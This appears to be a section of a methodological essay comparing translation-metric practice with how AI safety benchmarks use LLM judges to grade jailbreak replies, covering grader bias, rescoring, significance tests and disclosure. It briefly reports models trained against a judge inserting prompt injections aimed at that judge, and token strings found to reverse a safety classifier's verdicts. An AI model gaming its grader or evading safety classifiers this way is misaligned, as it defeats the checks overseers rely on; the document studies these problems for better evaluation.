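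HarmBench and JailbreakBench come closest to SacreBLEU, because researchers can keep copies of the graders. However, many researchers use HarmBench's requests without its classifier. Zhang graded the replies with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Dev and colleagues used four other general models. Two scores "on HarmBench" can therefore come from unrelated graders. StrongREJECT has the same problem, since researchers have run its rubric on GPT-4o-mini, a Qwen model and others.

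AILuminate's hidden prompts make it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but they also prevent outsiders from measuring how often its graders are wrong.

Keeping the same grader for years also preserves its mistakes. HarmBench's classifier was trained on GPT-4's labels in 2024, and it misses many harmful replies written as stories. Replacing it with a better grader would make new scores no longer comparable with old ones. Benchmarks that use a company's closed model as the grader will lose comparability anyway when the company retires the model.

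Even using the same grader for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can make different errors on different systems. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the UK and the US, therefore goes too far when it says that using the same criteria, rubrics and graders "ensures" that testers compare the outputs themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared the verdicts of nine judges with expert human annotations on more than 5,000 prompts and replies. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave inflated scores to their own replies and to those of other models from the same company. Using one of them to grade every system would favour that company. BLEU can also favour some systems, but it does not have this particular bias because it is not a language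 model.

### Rescoring stored replies

When a metric changes, translation researchers can rescore old outputs instead of copying old scores. WMT makes this easy by releasing the translations that teams submit. Both Post and Marie et al. used these translations to score the same text under several settings.

Safety researchers often cannot release the model outputs they graded, because a reply to a successful jailbreak may contain usable instructions for a weapon. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how well four leading models resist jailbreaks in areas such as chemical weapons and hacking. They published shortened examples of the harmful replies and gave the full versions only to the companies concerned, so outside researchers cannot run a different judge on the full replies.

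Two benchmarks partly avoid the limits on sharing dangerous material. StrongREJECT uses requests whose answers are easy to find online, and HarmBench's labelled validation set is public. Both sets omit the most dangerous material, on which judges may perform worse.

A trusted organisation could also hold the replies, run new graders on them and publish only the scores. NIST already runs a similar programme for test data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it began in July 2026 and tests models on hidden datasets with common metrics and scoring. The programme starts with models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and does not cover the grading of harmful outputs.

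AI companies can rescore their models' stored replies without publishing anything dangerous. OpenAI, for example, warns against comparing GPT-6 Astra's safety scores with those in earlier system cards, but it could make some comparisons possible by running the new grader on an older model's stored replies and publishing the old and new scores side by side. If the test requests had also changed, OpenAI would have to run the older model again.

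Testers cannot rescore outputs if they keep only the final verdicts. The International Network advises them to keep the full inputs and outputs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring settings and exact version of the code.

### Regular tests on fresh human labels

WMT tests graders every year on new translations, so researchers find out when a metric stops working well. No safety benchmark appears to have an equivalent. Researchers instead check their own judge once, on replies they collected themselves, and usually report the result in a paragraph or a small table.

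*ARES* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing weaknesses in a model's safety training, includes a human check of its LLM judge because reviewers had worried about the use of one. Three security researchers labelled 100 pairs of prompts and replies. They agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and, on average, with 96% of its "unsafe" labels. These results are reassuring about this judge on one kind of attack, but they don't show how it compares with another team's judge.

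One-off checks also make mistakes in error rates easy to overlook. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies. The paper reports that the judge was right about 234 of them, with a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. But 3.7% and 9.6% of 270 are 10 and 26, which add up to the 36 errors. Both figures must therefore be shares of all replies, whereas a false positive rate is a share of the harmless ones.

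The paper also gives the judge's precision as 94.4%, which makes it possible to calculate the real error rates. The judge flagged about 179 replies, 10 of them wrongly, and missed 26 of about 195 harmful ones. The false positive and false negative rates are both about 13%. The paper's conclusion that its attack success rates are too low still holds for this sample, because the judge missed more harmful replies than it flagged harmless ones.

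The published rates would distort another model's score if somebody used them to correct it. Suppose the same judge grades a safer model that gives harmful replies 5% of the time. At its real error rates, the judge would flag about 17% of the replies, and correcting that figure with the published rates would give an estimate of 15% harmful replies. Authors can prevent this by reporting how many harmful replies were flagged and unflagged, and the same two counts for harmless replies.

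A yearly campaign for safety graders would be harder to fund than WMT's. WMT already collects human ratings of translations to rank the competing systems, and mostly reuses them to test graders. Safety researchers rarely rank models by human ratings, so they would have to commission the labels separately. The raters would also need protection from disturbing material and, for some topics, specialist knowledge. However, the organisers would not need to publish the replies if teams sent them their graders, as some computing competitions already require.

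Until then, researchers can at least use a common procedure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) draws a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" from a large study of judges, and RAND's Judge Reliability Harness automates consistency tests, though neither provides the new human labels that make WMT useful.

### Significance tests

Significance tests help researchers avoid mistaking a chance difference for progress. They carry over to safety benchmarks without much difficulty and work on any benchmark that records a verdict for each request. Yet few benchmark papers of any kind include one.

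Readers cannot run McNemar's test from two published compliance rates, because the test depends only on the requests where the two models differ. Suppose models A and B comply with 30% and 26% of the same 400 requests. If A alone complied with 30 requests and B alone with 14, the p-value is about 0.02, which most researchers would call significant. If those counts were 80 and 64, the rates would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.2. Publishing the verdict for each request, without the replies, would let anyone run the test and would reveal nothing dangerous. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* uses this test to compare two versions of a rubric on the same outputs.

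A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. Zouhar and colleagues warn that a large enough test set can make almost any difference between two metric scores significant, and they recommend a tool that estimates how noticeable a score difference is to human raters. An attack success rate needs no such conversion if every success is equally serious. But when some replies reveal much more than others, a significance test cannot show whether a two-point difference is trivial or alarming.

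A significance test does not detect a biased grader either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical student testing whether an instruction to write plainly improves an AI system's feedback. The grader tends to score longer feedback higher, with a correlation of 0.43 between score and length. The instruction looks less useful than it is because it shortens the feedback, and a larger test would make the student more confident in the wrong result. The paper's software, evalstats, can correct the comparison using prediction-powered inference if people label a random sample of the outputs.

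### Several graders together

Zouhar and colleagues recommend running BLEU or chrF alongside COMET, because word or character matching easily catches the empty and wrong-language translations that COMET overrates. This works because the metrics fail on different outputs, whereas two LLM judges are more likely to make the same mistakes. Several judges have agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict for jailbroken replies.

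In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that several similar models don't outvote a different one. But correlation alone doesn't prove that judges share errors, since two accurate judges will also agree. Researchers can use human labels to check whether the judges are wrong about the same replies.

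The voting rule matters as much as the choice of judges. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of AI-written feedback. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because nearly all the judges were too lenient, majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. A correction based on five human-labelled datasets reduced it further, to 1.2%.

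The four-vote rule does not suit every safety benchmark. It helps with judges that accept too much, but a judge that flags too many harmless replies needs a stricter test for counting a reply as harmful. Timm and colleagues applied such a test. They used GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content, and counted a success only if the reply passed all three thresholds.

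On 600 labelled examples, this combination wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. This is expected when any one evaluator can veto a flag. If three evaluators each missed 9% of the successes independently, together they would miss 25%. All three scores also came from GPT-5.4-mini, so combining them offers little protection against a misunderstanding built into that model.

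### Where safety testing is harder

Translation researchers have seen developers tune systems to a metric, but attackers have a more direct reason to mislead a safety grader. Ordinary training can also produce outputs that mislead a grader, even without an attacker. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies models trained to score well with an LLM judge. In early experiments, the researchers saw adversarial outputs such as prompt injection, where an answer includes instructions to the judge. They added rules to the judge's prompt to prevent it, but they based those rules on tricks they had already seen, so the rules may not stop new ones.

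This conflicts with the first two remedies. Publishing everything about SacreBLEU does little harm, but Gao used a safety classifier's public weights to help find token strings that reversed its verdicts. A benchmark could publish one grader for developing attacks and keep a second private for final scores, with a fingerprint of the private grader's prompt in the signature. Outsiders would then need an independent body to check the private grader. HarmBench already uses separate classifiers for the two roles, but it publishes both, and they make many of the same mistakes.

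The definition of harm is a further obstacle. Translation raters disagree mostly about how serious an error is, whereas AI companies have different policies on what a model may say. Dual-use questions, which have both harmless and dangerous applications, are particularly difficult. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 such questions in chemistry that the data company Scale AI released in October 2026 with a US government centre at NIST. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that their ratings of how serious each question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Those models would be poor judges of the same questions without a more precise standard.

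Experts may not agree on that standard either. Timm and colleagues had two specialists rate each of their technical requests, and in chemistry and explosives the specialists partly disagreed about whether a request was feasible and harmful. Collecting more opinions would show how much people disagree but not settle which policy a benchmark should apply. Testers could grade the same replies under several published policies and report each result, which would show whether a model's ranking depends on the policy.

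Rare events are the biggest statistical problem. Every sentence in a translation test provides evidence of a system's quality, but a well-defended model may give a harmful reply only once in a thousand requests. Even with a perfect grader, a tester would need about 3,000 replies, none of them harmful, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

Grader errors make this much harder. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, a model that never gives a harmful reply would have a reported harm rate of 2.3%, and a model that gives one 1% of the time would have a reported rate of 3.0%. To tell these models apart, a tester has to know the false positive rate very precisely, and estimating it to within half the difference between the two reported rates would take about 6,300 labelled harmless replies. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a significance test for whether a model's failure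 rate is below a safety threshold, using a judge's estimated error rates. The test accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, but it still requires labels.

For rare harms, having people read every flagged reply often takes less work. If the second model gives 10,000 replies, the judge will flag about 300, of which 76 are harmful. Reading those 300 removes all the false alarms. The tester still has to estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed, but a sample of a few hundred unflagged replies will probably contain one or none of them.

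### What testers disclose and what official guidance covers

Timm and colleagues' leaderboard is one of the better examples of disclosure in 2026. They name the judge model, give the three thresholds, explain how they chose the 600 labelled examples and break down the errors by subject and tested model. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80.

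These details reveal a problem with the headline result, the number of "universal" jailbreaks found for each model. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. Because the judge missed 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to average a measured rate of 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67%. The count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

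The miss rate is probably lower for the strongest jailbreaks, since the team found ten universal ones for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. It is also only an estimate for the current leaderboard, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the four models in the labelled sample that also appears in the main results. The other three models in the main results are newer. The 89.0% overall agreement may also be slightly too high. The team relabelled only the examples on which people and the judge disagreed, which could raise agreement but not lower it.

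System cards from AI companies are the most widely read source of safety scores, but no audit appears to have counted how often they report the grader's version, prompt and error rates. OpenAI disclosed that it used LLM-based graders for GPT-5 and warned about GPT-6 Astra's scores. Both statements are useful, but neither gives enough information to rerun a grader or correct its scores.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance recommends having the judge score the same output several times, measuring its agreement with experts in a way that corrects for chance, and using at least two different models. The guidance also suggests giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing does not raise the mark for accuracy. In RAND's experiments, however, a single rubric matched expert marks better than one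 split into criteria. The best design may depend on the task, and testers can compare both on human-labelled examples.

Official guidance is more developed for tests of ability than for tests of harm. NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The UK AI Security Institute recommends its statistical model for assessing graders and tested systems together.

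In its July 2026 guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, the International Network advises testers to validate LLM judges against people on a representative sample, consider several judges or rubrics, and use prediction-powered inference. However, the guidance explicitly excludes red teaming, automated refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Those tests produce most attack success rates, so the guidance does not cover how many attempts to allow or how to validate a judge on jailbroken replies.
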